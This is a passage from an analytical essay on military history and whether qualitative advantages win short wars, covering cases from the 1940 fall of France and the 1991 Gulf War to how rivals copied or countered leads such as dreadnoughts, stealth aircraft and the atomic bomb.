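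The plan depended on the French moving north. General Maurice Gamelin, the French commander, meant to meet the Germans in Belgium along the River Dyle to keep the fighting off French soil. In March 1940 he extended the advance to Breda in the Netherlands and gave that task to the Seventh Army, until then his main reserve. The Germans knew from intercepted signals that he would advance. When they attacked, three French armies and most of the British force went north into Belgium.

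Gamelin had left second-rate divisions to hold Sedan. French planners thought an army would need more than a week to get through the Ardennes and bring up enough heavy guns to force a crossing of the Meuse. The Germans arrived in three days and used dive-bombers in place of heavy guns. According to Weapons and Warfare, a few infantry units won the crossing, and the tanks began to cross only in the early hours of 14 May.

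General Heinz Guderian, who commanded the panzer corps at Sedan, then drove west without waiting for the infantry to catch up. In the interview *Success of the German Army*, the historian Geoffrey Wawro calls this a tremendous risk because it exposed a 300-kilometre flank with no infantry behind it. The Allies failed to cut through that flank. About 338,000 of their soldiers escaped by sea from Dunkirk, and France signed an armistice on 22 June.

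BookPage puts French losses in 1940 at about 124,000 dead and 200,000 wounded. The German count at the time was about 27,000 dead and 111,000 wounded, though later estimates of the dead are higher. By these figures, the exchange ratio in killed and wounded was a little over two to one in Germany's favour. The Germans also took more than 1.5 million prisoners, and counting them raises the ratio above ten to one. The Germans won mainly by getting behind an army and cutting it off, which the attrition equations do not include.

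### Luck or judgment

Frieser (1995), in *The Blitzkrieg Legend*, the official German history of the 1940 campaign, concluded that both armies were solid, both plans were sound, and the German victory was not inevitable. MilPub (2010), a blog post on the book, lists moments when the Allies could have stopped the Germans. The French could have attacked in force in autumn 1939, while most of the German army was in Poland. In May their bombers could have hit the German supply columns that had jammed the Ardennes roads. The New York Journal of Books review of Lloyd Clark's later history, *Blitzkrieg*, adds that the French would have had several chances to disrupt or halt the advance if they had grouped their tanks as the Germans did.

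May puts more weight on the Allies' misreading of their enemy. Publishers Weekly's *Strange Victory* summarises his argument that the French expected a head-on battle in central Belgium and had prepared to fight one. The University of Sydney's *Ernest May, 'Strange Victory'* says May considered misunderstanding German intentions the Allies' main error. The Germans studied their opponents more carefully. In staff war games that winter, an intelligence officer played the French commander and reacted as slowly as he thought the real one would. The results helped persuade Franz Halder, the German army's chief of staff, that the Ardennes attack could work.

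Quarterly Review's *Victory in the West 1940 Accident or Design* entirely rejects luck as an explanation for the German victory. The essay is polemical and far too admiring of Hitler, but it makes one good objection, that a long chain of accidents is unlikely to favour the same side every time. The Germans chose to put radios in their tanks and trained their commanders to act on their own judgment, so Guderian's breakout from Sedan against Halder's instructions owed something to that training.

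That doesn't rule out luck. The Allied mistakes were connected, because once the best troops and the reserve had gone north, every later delay did more damage. People also look for long chains of accidents only after a spectacular win. If French bombers had caught the German columns in the Ardennes, historians would now explain why the plan was reckless.

It seems fair to credit German judgment with the bait in the north and German training with the speed after Sedan. The German traffic jams escaped bombing by luck. The plan was a gamble that Germany's own generals thought unlikely to succeed, and its one success is weak evidence that German leaders reliably judged better than French ones. The plan also contained no secret that the French could not have discovered. Richardson, in *Fall Gelb & the German Blitzkrieg of 1940*, a US Army monograph, denies that it was a major breakthrough in campaign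 planning, and Tooze sees it largely as an application of classical principles.

### The same army in the Soviet Union

The German army invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941 with the same methods and many of the same commanders as in 1940. It had about three million soldiers and some 3,500 tanks. The Red Army had a similar number of men in the west and several times as many tanks, though many did not run. Stalin had dismissed the warnings, so the attack came as a surprise. The panzer divisions encircled whole Soviet armies at Minsk, Smolensk, Kiev and Vyazma.

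By the end of 1941 the Red Army had lost about 4.5 million men, more than three million of them dead, missing or captured. German casualties in the east were about 830,000, so the exchange ratio was better than five to one in Germany's favour. Germany was winning the war of attrition by a wide margin, because the Soviet population was less than two and a half times its own. France had given up in 1940 after losing fewer than two million men, but the Red Army counter-attacked outside Moscow on 5 December.

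Distance explains part of the difference. The panzers had to cover about 150 miles from Sedan to the Channel, but Moscow was some 600 miles from the frontier. Most German infantry walked, and horses pulled most of the guns. The tanks had to wait after each encirclement for the infantry to close the ring, and German engineers had to convert Soviet railways to the German gauge before trains could supply the front. Each halt gave the Soviet command time to build another defensive line.

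The Soviet Union also had far more reserves than the Germans had assumed. In August 1941 Halder wrote in his diary that the Germans had expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had already counted 360. Many of the new divisions had little training and few weapons, but German troops still had to fight them. Meanwhile Soviet workers moved more than 1,500 factories east, out of reach.

This was a failure of strategic judgment by much the same men who had chosen the Ardennes plan. In a memorandum of October 1939, quoted in the Quarterly Review essay, Hitler had warned that time was not on Germany's side and that a long war would threaten its access to food and raw materials. In 1941 he responded to that danger by gambling on another short campaign, against a country whose army his staff had undercounted by almost half.

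The Germans kept their lead in skill after the short campaign failed. Dupuy calculated that at Kursk in July 1943, 100 German soldiers on the southern front caused 5.8 Soviet casualties a day, while 100 Soviet soldiers caused 1.2 German ones. The gap was wider in the tank battle at Prokhorovka, at 7.7 to 1.0. But the Germans had delayed the attack for two months, partly to wait for new tanks, and the Soviets used that time to fortify. According to the Hoover Institution essay, more than 150 of the first 200 Panthers, the new medium tank, were out of action within 48 hours, mostly from breakdowns. The delay probably helped the defenders more than the attackers.

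The essay also compares 24,000 Soviet T-34 tanks built in 1943 with 1,800 German Panthers, which exaggerates the gap. The Soviet figure is close to the total for all Soviet tanks and self-propelled guns that year, and Germany built many other types besides the Panther. Counting all types, the Soviet Union built about twice as many armoured vehicles as Germany, which is a large lead over an enemy that was also fighting in Italy and preparing to defend France against invasion.

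By the official Russian count, about 8.7 million Soviet military personnel died in the war, against perhaps four million Germans in the east, a ratio of a little over two to one. The Soviet Union mobilised about 34 million people and Germany about 18 million. Germany therefore needed nearly two Soviet deaths for each of its own even if it sent every man east, which it could not do. The comparison is rough, since it leaves out Germany's allies and the Soviet prisoners who died of hunger and neglect in German camps. Most of the lopsided Soviet losses came in the first 18 months.

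By 1944 the Red Army had learned to do what the Germans had done in 1941. In June it attacked in Belarus, where the German command did not expect the main blow, and destroyed most of 28 divisions in a few weeks. Germany no longer had the reserves to replace them.

### Israel and its neighbours, 1967 to 1982

By Dupuy's figures, Egypt, Jordan and Syria had about 328,000 troops against Israel's 200,000 in June 1967. He considered the two sides' ground weapons comparable in sophistication. Israel's advantage was in training and, above all, a rehearsed air attack.

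On the morning of 5 June 1967, nearly the whole Israeli air force, about 200 combat aircraft, flew low towards Egypt's airfields, arriving after the Egyptian dawn patrols had landed. Israeli ground crews could refuel and re-arm a jet in under ten minutes, so each aircraft flew several missions a day, which let a small air force fly as many missions as a larger one. Egypt lost roughly 300 aircraft that day, most of them on the ground. No longer threatened from the air, the Israeli army took the Sinai peninsula, the West Bank and the Golan Heights within the week. Fewer than 1,000 Israeli soldiers died, against at least 10,000 on the Arab side. Dupuy thought the war could not show whether people or technology mattered more, because both had helped Israel win control of the air.

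Egypt and Syria had six years to find an answer to Israel's air force, and the Soviet Union replaced their lost equipment. They bought Soviet anti-aircraft missiles and guns rather than trying to match Israel's pilots, and built a belt of these weapons behind each front. When they attacked on 6 October 1973, this time surprising Israel, their infantry could fight without Israeli jets overhead. Dupuy writes that the Arab troops fought well and bravely under this protection, and that people saw only then how much control of the air had mattered in 1967. Israel lost about 100 aircraft in less than three weeks, mostly to ground fire.

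The missiles protected only the forces within their range. On 14 October Egypt sent its tanks beyond most of its missile cover and lost about 250 of them in a day. Israeli troops then crossed the Suez Canal, overran missile sites from the ground and surrounded an Egyptian army. Dupuy calls the end of the war a virtual stalemate, which understates Israel's position in the last days, but he found that the Israelis fought much more effectively. Still, about 2,700 Israelis had died, nearly three times as many as in 1967, and the exchange ratio had dropped to between three and seven to one. Egypt regained the Sinai under the 1979 peace treaty.

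Israel spent the next nine years working out how to counter the missiles. When Israel invaded Lebanon in June 1982, Syria had 19 missile batteries in and around the Bekaa Valley in eastern Lebanon. On 9 June Israel flew drones over the valley as decoys. Syrian crews switched on their radars to track them, which revealed the batteries' positions, and Israeli aircraft and artillery destroyed 17 of the 19 that day. Syria sent up fighters to defend the valley. Israeli radar aircraft detected them as they took off, and jamming cut the Syrian pilots off from their ground controllers. By the usual account, which rests largely on Israeli claims, Israel shot down more than 80 Syrian aircraft within days and lost none in air combat.

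Later that year visiting American generals asked Rafael Eytan, the Israeli chief of staff, whether this proved that American weapons were better than Soviet ones. He answered that the result would have been the same if the two sides had swapped weapons, and Dupuy reports this with approval. Eytan was hardly a neutral judge of his own soldiers, and Dupuy also says that Israel regained the skies because its air technology was superior to Syria's air defences. Without the drones, jammers and radar aircraft, good pilots would have faced the same problem as in 1973. But the Israelis had also worked out how to combine these tools, and the result alone doesn't show how much the equipment and the way it was used each contributed. Tollast and Watling met this difficulty in case after case and concluded that technological advantage can be understood only alongside tactics and terrain.

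The air battle did not decide the war in Lebanon. Syria's army stayed in the country, and Israel kept troops in the south until 2000, fighting Hezbollah, a Shia militia that formed in response to the invasion.

### Iraq, 1991

The Gulf War was the most one-sided of the four. Biddle (1996) reports in *Victory Misunderstood* that the coalition lost 240 of its 795,000 troops, fewer than one in 3,000. That rate was less than a tenth of Israel's in 1967 or 1982 and less than a twentieth of Germany's in France in 1940. The best published prewar forecast of losses was too high by a factor of three, and most forecasts were too high by more than a factor of ten.

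Biddle found that about 2,000 Iraqi tanks survived the six weeks of bombing before the 1991 ground attack. The Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops, had lost fewer than a quarter of its tanks. Many conscripts at the border surrendered at once, but the Guard and some regular armoured units fought back with at least 600 tanks between them. These findings count against the most common explanation of the victory, that stealth aircraft and guided bombs had destroyed the Iraqi army or its morale before the ground attack began.

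He found similar gaps in the other explanations. American M1A1 tanks had better armour, guns and sights than anything Iraq had, yet the US Marines attacked in older tanks and lost fewer of them than the Army did. The coalition's wide sweep around the Iraqi flank was clever, but its tanks then attacked Guard positions that faced them. Numbers did not explain the result everywhere either. At Medina Ridge an American brigade destroyed an Iraqi brigade of about the same size without a single American death. Iraqi soldiers were certainly less skilled, but the skill gap was probably no wider than the one between Israel and the Arab armies in 1967, when Israel's loss rate was more than ten times the coalition's in 1991.

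Biddle argued that skill and technology multiplied each other's effect. Advanced weapons made Iraqi mistakes far more damaging than the same mistakes would have been in 1967, and only skilled attackers could take full advantage.

### The Battle of 73 Easting

His main evidence comes from the Battle of 73 Easting on 26 February, when three troops of an American armoured cavalry regiment ran into a Republican Guard brigade in a sandstorm. One troop, with nine tanks and twelve Bradley armoured vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi T-72 tanks and 32 other armoured vehicles in about 40 minutes. In the whole battle the Iraqis lost 113 armoured vehicles. Iraqi fire destroyed one Bradley, and American fire apparently destroyed another.

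The Iraqis had parked their tanks behind heaps of loose sand instead of digging them in. The heaps were the only features on a flat plain, so they showed where each tank was from thousands of metres away, and American shells went through both the sand and the tank. Iraqi observation posts gave no warning. Many crews seem to have taken the first explosions for another air raid and run to the shelters, leaving their tanks empty. They had learned to do that during weeks of bombing, so air power helped the ground forces even where it had hit few vehicles. American gunners hit with 85% of their shots.

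After the war the Institute for Defense Analyses, a research centre that works for the Pentagon, and the US Army reconstructed the battle vehicle by vehicle from ground surveys and interviews with the soldiers. They could then simulate it on a computer and change one factor at a time. Biddle used simulations that varied two American technologies (thermal sights, which work through dust and darkness, and control of the air), two Iraqi errors (poor positions and no warning), and the American formation.

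| American technology | Iraqi errors | American formation | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions, no warning (as in the real battle) | Massed | 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | No warning | Massed | 5 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions | Massed | About 2 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Neither | Massed | Almost 50 |
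| Control of the air only | Poor positions, no warning | Massed | 16 |
| Control of the air only | Poor positions | Massed | 39 |
| Neither | Poor positions, no warning | Massed | 40 |
| Thermal sights and control of the air | Poor positions, no warning | Strung out | More than 25 |

When the simulated Iraqis made both errors, they lost 86 vehicles and the Americans lost two, an exchange ratio of 43 to one. When they made neither, they lost about 30 and the Americans almost 50, a ratio of about 0.6 to one, even though the American weapons were the same. The thermal sights could not detect tanks below ground level, so the fight began at short range, where Iraqi gunners could also see their targets.

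The effects depend heavily on one another. Correcting the Iraqi positions raised American losses by only three vehicles when the defenders had no warning, but by nearly 50 when they did.

These results fit Biddle's general view that a technological lead helps least against a skilled army. He added that at the Army's training centre in California, American units with real M1A1s almost always lost mock battles to a skilled resident force that simulated T-72s. However, that force fights on the same ground all year, an advantage no army in a real war can count on to the same degree.

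The simulations could also mean that a technological lead wins battles against an army that is good but not nearly flawless, as most good armies are. Biddle (1997) explains in *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"* that the simulated Iraqis performed at American standards in everything except the errors he gave them. So the defenders who lost almost everything while destroying two or five vehicles were excellent troops who had made one serious mistake. Near-peers also make serious mistakes. For example, the French Sixth Army packed its men into the forward trenches in May 1918, long after others had learned better. One simulated battle in open desert can't show how often such mistakes would happen over a campaign, or how soon an army would stop making them.

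### The case for technology

Technology mattered a great deal in Biddle's own simulations. Removing both American technologies raised American losses from two vehicles to 40, nearly as much as correcting both Iraqi errors did. Armies as unskilled as Iraq's had lost earlier wars less lopsidedly, so something new must have contributed in 1991. Biddle agrees that it was the weapons, but argues that they could not have produced the result alone.

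His critics thought he gave technology too little credit. By his account, Thomas Keaney implied that air technology was the main cause, and Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts credited "situation awareness", the coalition's better knowledge of where everyone was. Daryl Press argued that the coalition had two advantages, skill and technology, either of which was enough. At the Burqan oil field, poorly equipped Marines beat off an Iraqi counter-attack without loss, and Press took this to show that skill was enough. At Wadi al-Batin the Iraqis fought at close range, and Press argued that their shells could not penetrate the M1's armour, which suggested that technology was enough too.

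Biddle replied that defenders had often repelled clumsy attacks with few losses, whatever weapons they used, so Burqan shows little about attacking prepared positions. At Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks shot very badly, scoring only four to eleven hits at point-blank range, but still knocked out four M1s from the side or rear. These are good answers on the details. Biddle also objected more broadly that Press had explained an ordinary lopsided victory, when the puzzle was the historically low loss rate. But the coalition would have won whether it lost one soldier in 3,000 or one in 300. On whether a better force wins quickly, Press is probably right that Iraq would have lost either way.

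In 1991 the coalition freed Kuwait and stopped. Saddam Hussein stayed in power, and the United States policed Iraqi airspace for twelve years before invading in 2003 to remove him. War on the Rocks faults Washington for failing to build a durable regional order after the 1991 war. Other armies studied the war closely. According to The Diplomat's *What the Gulf War Teaches About the Future of War* (2018), the Chinese military mainly concluded that its services needed to fight together using modern technology, and gave too little weight to the training behind the American performance. Serbia, with far less money, blunted Western air power in 1999 mostly by hiding from it.

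### What the victories share

In all four cases the loser made a serious mistake, either beforehand or in the opening hours, that the winner had planned to exploit. France sent its reserve to the wrong place, Egypt left its aircraft parked in the open, Syria switched on its radars in response to decoys, and Iraq left its tanks in plain sight. Surprise mattered in each case, though in different ways. Israel had openly threatened the Syrian missiles for a year before the 1982 attack, so only the method came as a surprise.

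France was defeated in six weeks and Egypt in six days, so neither had time to recover. Iraq had more than five months between invading Kuwait and the first bombs, and another five weeks of bombing before the ground attack, but it still did not dig in its tanks. Time helps an army that can use it, as Egypt and Syria did after 1967 and the Soviet Union did after 1941.

Of the losers, only France was a near-peer, judged by resources at the start of the war. The Arab states of 1967 came close. They had more people than Israel but less of almost everything else, though Soviet supplies let them replace their losses and adapt. Syria on its own in 1982 did not come close, and Iraq in 1991 certainly did not. Even Germany's victory in 1940 was decisive only against France, because Britain fought on and Germany had no way to get its army across the Channel.

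These cases are famous because they were decisive, so they can show that better forces sometimes win quickly, but not how often. A fairer list would include attackers who expected their better force to win a short war against a comparable opponent, whatever the outcome.

Iraq expected a quick victory when it attacked Iran on 22 September 1980, after the Iranian revolution had purged much of the officer corps. It opened with an air strike on Iranian airfields modelled on Israel's in 1967, but Iran had put its aircraft in concrete shelters. Iranian jets were bombing Iraq the next day, and the war lasted eight years. Germany also failed to win quickly in 1914 and 1941. It did defeat France quickly in 1940, and in 1866 Prussia, with faster-firing rifles and quicker mobilisation, defeated Austria in seven weeks. Two successes in five cases is far too small a sample to give a rate, and somebody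 else would choose a different five, but these cases suggest that quick victory over a near-peer is possible and that attackers expect it more often than they get it.

In both successes, the winner had a good army and also offered terms the loser could accept. In 1866 Bismarck, Prussia's chief minister, took no Austrian land for Prussia, and Austria made peace while it still had an army. In 1940 Germany left the French a government and part of their country, and the new French leaders preferred that to fighting on from North Africa. In 1941 Germany offered the Soviet Union nothing that its leaders or people could have accepted, and treated prisoners so badly that surrender soon looked worse than fighting. The Soviet Union lost more than twice as many men in six months as France had lost in six weeks, but kept fighting.

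## How quickly rivals copy or counter an advantage

A rival can overcome a qualitative lead by copying it, countering it or outproducing the leader, and the Soviet Union did all three against Germany. Copying takes time because the rival has to learn to make and use the weapon or method. A countermeasure may cost far less than the weapon and arrive sooner than a copy, but it usually removes only part of the lead. If the rival outproduces the leader, the quality gap remains but no longer makes up for the rival's numbers, and the leader loses.

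### What a rival needs in order to copy

Michael Horowitz (2010) argues in *The Diffusion of Military Power* that a state's ability to copy a military innovation depends on its "adoption capacity", meaning the money to buy or build the technology and an organisation able to change how it recruits, trains and fights. Expensive innovations spread mainly among rich states. Innovations that disrupt existing careers and habits spread slowly even among rich states, and states that cannot adopt them may respond in another way, such as by forming an alliance. The longest leads should therefore come from innovations that are both expensive and disruptive. On the Western Front, defence in depth spread much more slowly than gas, which fits the organisational half of the theory.

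But organisational capacity is hard to measure in advance. Horowitz tested part of his theory on terrorist groups that took up suicide bombing, using a group's age as a measure of its rigidity. Critics writing for H-Diplo/ISSF, an online security-studies forum, argued that size was a better measure. If scholars can reasonably disagree about the measure, the theory is probably better at explaining past adoptions than at predicting the next one.

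Horowitz thought copying a particular piece of hardware was usually the easy part. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argue that this was true a century ago but no longer is. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of software, the F-22 on 1.7 million and the F-35 on 5.6 million. Each added part can interfere with the others, and a stealth aircraft shows up on radar if three screw heads stick out by an eighth of an inch.

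Much of the knowledge needed to solve such problems is tacit. Engineers learn it from experience and cannot fully write it down, so a spy who steals the blueprints doesn't get it. Even the United States lost some of its own knowledge of how to make Fogbank, a secret material in its nuclear warheads. When it tried to make the material again, it had few records from the 1980s and almost none of the original staff, and the work took ten years and more than $90 million.

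Gilli and Gilli test their argument by comparing Germany before 1914 with China today. In 1906 Britain commissioned HMS Dreadnought, an all-big-gun battleship that made earlier battleships obsolete. Germany had little more than a decade of experience in building warships, and its navy had ignored intelligence about the new design, yet it copied the ship in three to five years. At Jutland in 1916, by their figures, German heavy guns were nearly as accurate as British ones, hitting with 2.3% of their shells compared with 2.45%.

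China had far more help, including the wreck of an American F-117 stealth aircraft and some fifty terabytes of data that its hackers took from Pentagon servers, among them designs for stealth fighters. But its J-20 stealth fighter entered service only in 2017, twelve years after the F-22, and Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior in shape, engines and software. They estimated that imitation saved China 14 to 20% of the F-22's price. Their own figures, $100–120 million for the J-20 and $143 million for the F-22, give a saving of 16 to 30%, which is still modest given how much China stole.

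The comparison has a weakness, because new weapons now take every country longer to develop. Britain designed and built the Dreadnought in about two years, and Germany's first equivalent came three years after it. The F-22 took about twenty years to develop, and the J-20 came twelve years after it. Modern leads last longer in years, but not relative to development time.

Gilli and Gilli also say little about trade, as The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out. Governments would hardly need export controls if technical difficulty were enough to stop rivals. One of Gilli and Gilli's own examples supports this criticism. Soviet spies learned how America made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet machine tools were not accurate enough to cut them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought better machines from the Japanese firm Toshiba, with controls from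 a Norwegian company, and American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines.

### China's aircraft, missiles and ships in 2026

Gilli and Gilli have been most clearly right about engines. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), they noted that even one engine failure in a thousand would be too many for a single-engine fighter. China spent about $22 billion on a fighter engine between 2010 and 2015. Yet Newdick (2026) reports in *China's Upgraded J-20A Stealth Fighter Makes Its Zhuhai Debut* that the upgraded J-20As that rehearsed for the Zhuhai airshow in December 2026 still had engines of the older WS-10 family. China designed the stronger WS-15 to let the J-20 fly supersonically without using its afterburners, but nobody outside China knows how many aircraft have it. Li (2026) reports in *China's state media gives key details on China's upgraded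 J-20A* that a commentator on Chinese state television claimed home-built engines already allow this, but no independent source confirms it.

China's production has grown faster than its engines have improved. RUSI's *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats* estimates that China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and 300 in mid-2025, and was building about 120 a year by late 2025. Business Standard's *How many stealth jets does China really have?* reports an estimate of about 500 delivered by mid-2026. The counts differ slightly, partly because new aircraft wait before joining a unit, but at 120 a year either would reach about 1,000 by the end of 2030. The United States stopped production at fewer than 200 F-22s, but its total stealth fleet is larger than China's because of the F-35.

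China has overtaken the country it was following in air-to-air missiles. RUSI judges that China's PL-15 and PL-17 have longer range and fly faster than the American and European missiles now in service, so if opposing fighters fire at the same moment, the Chinese missile will probably arrive first. In May 2025 Pakistani fighters used the export version of the PL-15 to shoot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales, which Pakistan says was 200 km away.

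China counters American carriers and air bases with missiles that can hit them from its own territory. The U.S. Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) lists the DF-21 and DF-17 with ranges of 1,500 to 2,000 km and the DF-26 with 3,000 to 4,000 km, all able to strike land targets or ships. China had no current American model to copy, because a treaty with Moscow barred the United States from having any ground-launched missiles of these ranges until 2019.

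China has made the same choice with bombers. According to NDU Press (2025), the US National Defense University's publisher, the H-6 still derives from a 1950s Soviet design, and China's stealth bomber, the H-20, has not yet appeared. America has had stealth bombers since the 1990s. But an H-6 armed with long-range missiles can reach targets 4,000 to 5,500 km away without flying near their defences, so China has been able to wait for a stealth bomber of its own.

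Carriers are a better test of Horowitz's theory than stealth, because a country has to learn to run a flight deck as well as build the ship. According to Chomsky's *U.S. Department of War report outlines Chinese military growth and security risks*, China commissioned its first carrier, a hull bought half-finished from Ukraine, in 2012, a second in 2019 and the catapult-equipped Fujian on 5 November 2025. It did not operate two carriers together until October 2024. The US Department of War expects China to have nine by 2035. Gilli and Gilli reported that the J-15 fighter could take off from a ski-jump deck with only half its fuel or four missiles, a limit the catapults should ease.

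Gilli and Gilli were therefore right that the F-22 is hard to copy, and they were careful to say that China was not bound to fail. Their article is much less informative about the overall balance. China has narrowed the gap by building many good aircraft, which may not equal the F-22, and missiles that threaten the bases, tankers and carriers that American fighters depend on.

### The Battle of the Atlantic

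The fight between German submarines and Allied convoys lasted long enough that the effects of countermeasures can be seen separately from those of one side outproducing the other. The table uses British official historian Stephen Roskill's totals for Allied and neutral merchant ships that submarines sank in all oceans, and for German submarine losses.

| Year | Ships sunk by submarines | U-boats lost | Ships sunk per U-boat lost |
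|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 (from September) | 114 | 9 | 12.7 |
| 1940 | 471 | 24 | 19.6 |
| 1941 | 432 | 35 | 12.3 |
| 1942 | 1,160 | 87 | 13.3 |
| 1943 | 463 | 237 | 2.0 |
| 1944 | 132 | 242 | 0.5 |
| 1945 (to May) | 56 | 151 | 0.4 |

German submarines did best in 1940 because they attacked in groups at night on the surface, where British sonar could not detect them. From 1941 the British countered with radar small enough for escort ships, and from the middle of that year they also read German naval codes. On 1 February 1942 the U-boats in the Atlantic changed to a harder cipher, which the British could not read until December. This contributed to the huge shipping losses of 1942, but a bigger cause was that ships off the American coast at first sailed alone past lit-up towns.

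Each side soon countered the other's new equipment. In June 1942 British aircraft began using radar and a searchlight to surprise U-boats on the surface at night. By August the Germans were fitting U-boats with a receiver that warned them of the radar. In March 1943 the aircraft changed to a shorter wavelength that the receiver could not pick up, and the Germans did not field one that could until autumn. That September the Germans introduced a torpedo that homed on the sound of an escort's propellers, and within weeks escorts were towing noisemakers to draw it away.

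The balance changed in spring 1943. Submarines sank 108 ships in March and 50 in May, while U-boat losses rose from 15 to 41. On 24 May Admiral Karl Dönitz withdrew his boats from the main convoy routes. The Allies beat them mostly with equipment already in service. Escorts had carried the radar for two years, and a few long-range Liberator bombers had been flying over the Atlantic since 1941. But until that spring the Allies had too few Liberators, spare escorts and small aircraft carriers to cover the middle of the ocean, where convoys sailed without air protection.

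Allied shipbuilding would probably have defeated the U-boats anyway. In 1942 the Allies lost about 7.8 million tons of merchant shipping to all causes and built about seven million. In 1943 they built about 14 million. Even if Germany had repeated 1942, its best year, the merchant fleet would have grown by some six million tons. Germany could no longer win by sinking ships faster than the Allies built them, though Britain might have gone short of particular imports, and many of the new ships were for the Pacific.

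Germany regained a lead in quality with the Type XXI submarine, which could travel underwater at about 17 knots, faster than many escorts could search. Germany commissioned more than 100 of them, but only two set out on war patrols before the surrender, and neither sank a ship.

### Air defences from Iraq to Serbia

Iraq in 1991 and Serbia in 1999 had much the same Soviet air defence missiles, mostly designs from the 1950s and 1960s. In Iraq, the coalition sent decoy drones ahead of its first raids, as Israel had in Lebanon. Iraqi crews switched on their radars, and American aircraft fired missiles that homed in on the signals. After that, the surviving crews mostly kept their radars off. F-117s flew nearly 1,300 missions without being hit.

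Serbian crews had eight years to learn from the 1991 Gulf War before NATO began bombing on 24 March 1999 to force Serbia's army out of Kosovo. The battery commander Zoltán Dani kept his radar on for no more than about 20 seconds at a time and moved his launchers often. On 27 March his crew shot down an F-117 with an SA-3, a missile that entered service in 1961. The Americans had made this easier by sending F-117s along similar routes night after night. Serbian gunners shot down only one other crewed NATO aircraft, an F-16, during the 78-day campaign.

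The Serbian countermeasures worked mainly by helping weapons survive. The RAND analyst Benjamin Lambeth found that NATO could confirm destroying only three of about 25 mobile batteries of SA-6 missiles. For much of the war, the surviving missiles kept NATO aircraft above 15,000 feet, where pilots had trouble telling tanks from the dummies Serbian troops had built. NATO eventually claimed hits on 93 tanks, but *Newsweek* reported that a US Air Force team searching Kosovo afterwards had found the wrecks of 14. The attacker's weapons had improved since 1991, when about 8% of the coalition's bombs and missiles were guided, compared with about a third of NATO's.

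Woods, hills and cloud also helped the Serbs, and the Iraqis had none of these. NATO still kept its lead by some measures, losing two aircraft in some 38,000 flights, about a sixth of the coalition's combat loss rate in 1991. The Serbs gave way in June, after NATO turned to bombing bridges, power stations and factories that nobody could hide, and after Russia stopped backing them. Serbia was far too small to be a near-peer. A larger state using the same methods could have used the time it gained to rebuild.

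### How long leads have lasted

| Advantage | Leader had it | Rival first had it | Rival had it in numbers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreadnought battleship | Britain, 1906 | Germany, 1909 (3 years) | 1914: 13 against Britain's 20 (8 years) | Gilli and Gilli; fleet lists for 1914 |
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 (4 years) | About 1955: 200 against 2,400 (10 years) | Kristensen and Norris |
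| Precision weapons (conventional land-attack cruise missile) | United States, mid-1980s | China, by 2008 (over 20 years) | About 2010: 200 to 500 (about 25 years) | Pentagon reports of 2008 and 2010 |
| Stealth combat aircraft | United States, 1983 (F-117) and 2005 (F-22) | China, 2017 (34 or 12 years) | 2025: about 300 (42 or 20 years) | Gilli and Gilli; RUSI |

How quickly a rival seems to catch up depends on which weapon and rival are chosen. The United States first dropped laser-guided bombs on Vietnam in 1968, and the Soviet Union had its own within about a decade, which would make the US lead in precision weapons look much shorter. It also depends on how many weapons a rival must have before it counts as having caught up. By 1914 Germany had 13 dreadnoughts and had matched the quality of Britain's, but Britain stayed ahead at sea because it had built many more ships.

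The American nuclear monopoly ended sooner than American leaders expected. In July 1949 the CIA thought mid-1953 the most likely date for a Soviet bomb, but the Soviet Union tested one the next month. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist who had worked on the American bomb, had given the Soviets its design. Soviet engineers had also copied the B-29, the bomber that carried the American weapons, from aircraft that landed in the Soviet Far East in 1944. Their version flew in 1947. Both cases fit poorly with Gilli and Gilli's argument that complex weapons are hard to copy, since the bomb and the B-29 were among the most complex of their day. But the Soviet state spent enormous sums on both, and it had excellent physicists who could understand what Fuchs sent.

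The United States had few bombs during its nuclear monopoly. According to declassified figures, it had 13 in 1947, 50 in 1948 and 170 in 1949. In May 1949 an American military committee under General Hubert Harmon concluded that the planned atomic attack would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40% but would not by itself bring surrender. By the time the arsenal was large enough to do much more, the Soviet Union had bombs too. Hans Kristensen and Robert Norris, who track nuclear arsenals, estimate that in 1960 the Soviet Union had about 1,600 and the United States 18,600.

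### Using a lead before it erodes

A lead can decide a war only if the leader uses it at scale before it erodes. The useful period starts when the leader has enough of a weapon to win, which may be years after the first one appears, and ends when the rival has enough copies or countermeasures to prevent that. If the war outlasts this period, the lead can still save lives and gain ground, and may leave the leader with the larger force, but other factors will have to decide the war.

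The United States lost its atomic monopoly at about the time it had built enough bombs for the advantage to matter. Germany's Type XXI submarine never reached that stage before the war ended. German armoured methods defeated France in 1940 before it could adapt, but the Soviet Union survived long enough to do so.

A commander with a new weapon must choose between using a few immediately, which warns the enemy, as the British did with 49 tanks on the Somme, and waiting, which gives the enemy time to find out. In 1942 the British had strips of foil that would fill German radar screens with false echoes, but they held them back for more than a year for fear that the Germans would copy the idea. The Germans had already invented it and were holding it back for the same reason. On 24 July 1943 the British used the strips over Hamburg and lost 12 of 791 bombers, or 1.5%, compared with about 6% on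 earlier raids there. German fighters soon began hunting bombers by eye over the burning cities, and then received a radar that the strips did not affect. British losses were back above 5% in the raids on Berlin that winter. The British had used the strips at scale from the first night, but bombing worked too slowly for a few months of advantage to decide the war.

### Three American bets on quality

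American governments have deliberately relied on quality to offset an enemy's numbers, an approach they call an offset strategy. The first began in 1953, when President Eisenhower chose to rely on nuclear weapons instead of matching the Soviet army man for man. By about 1960 Soviet missiles could reach American cities. In 1967 NATO formally dropped its plan to answer any major attack with immediate nuclear retaliation, because the threat was no longer believable.

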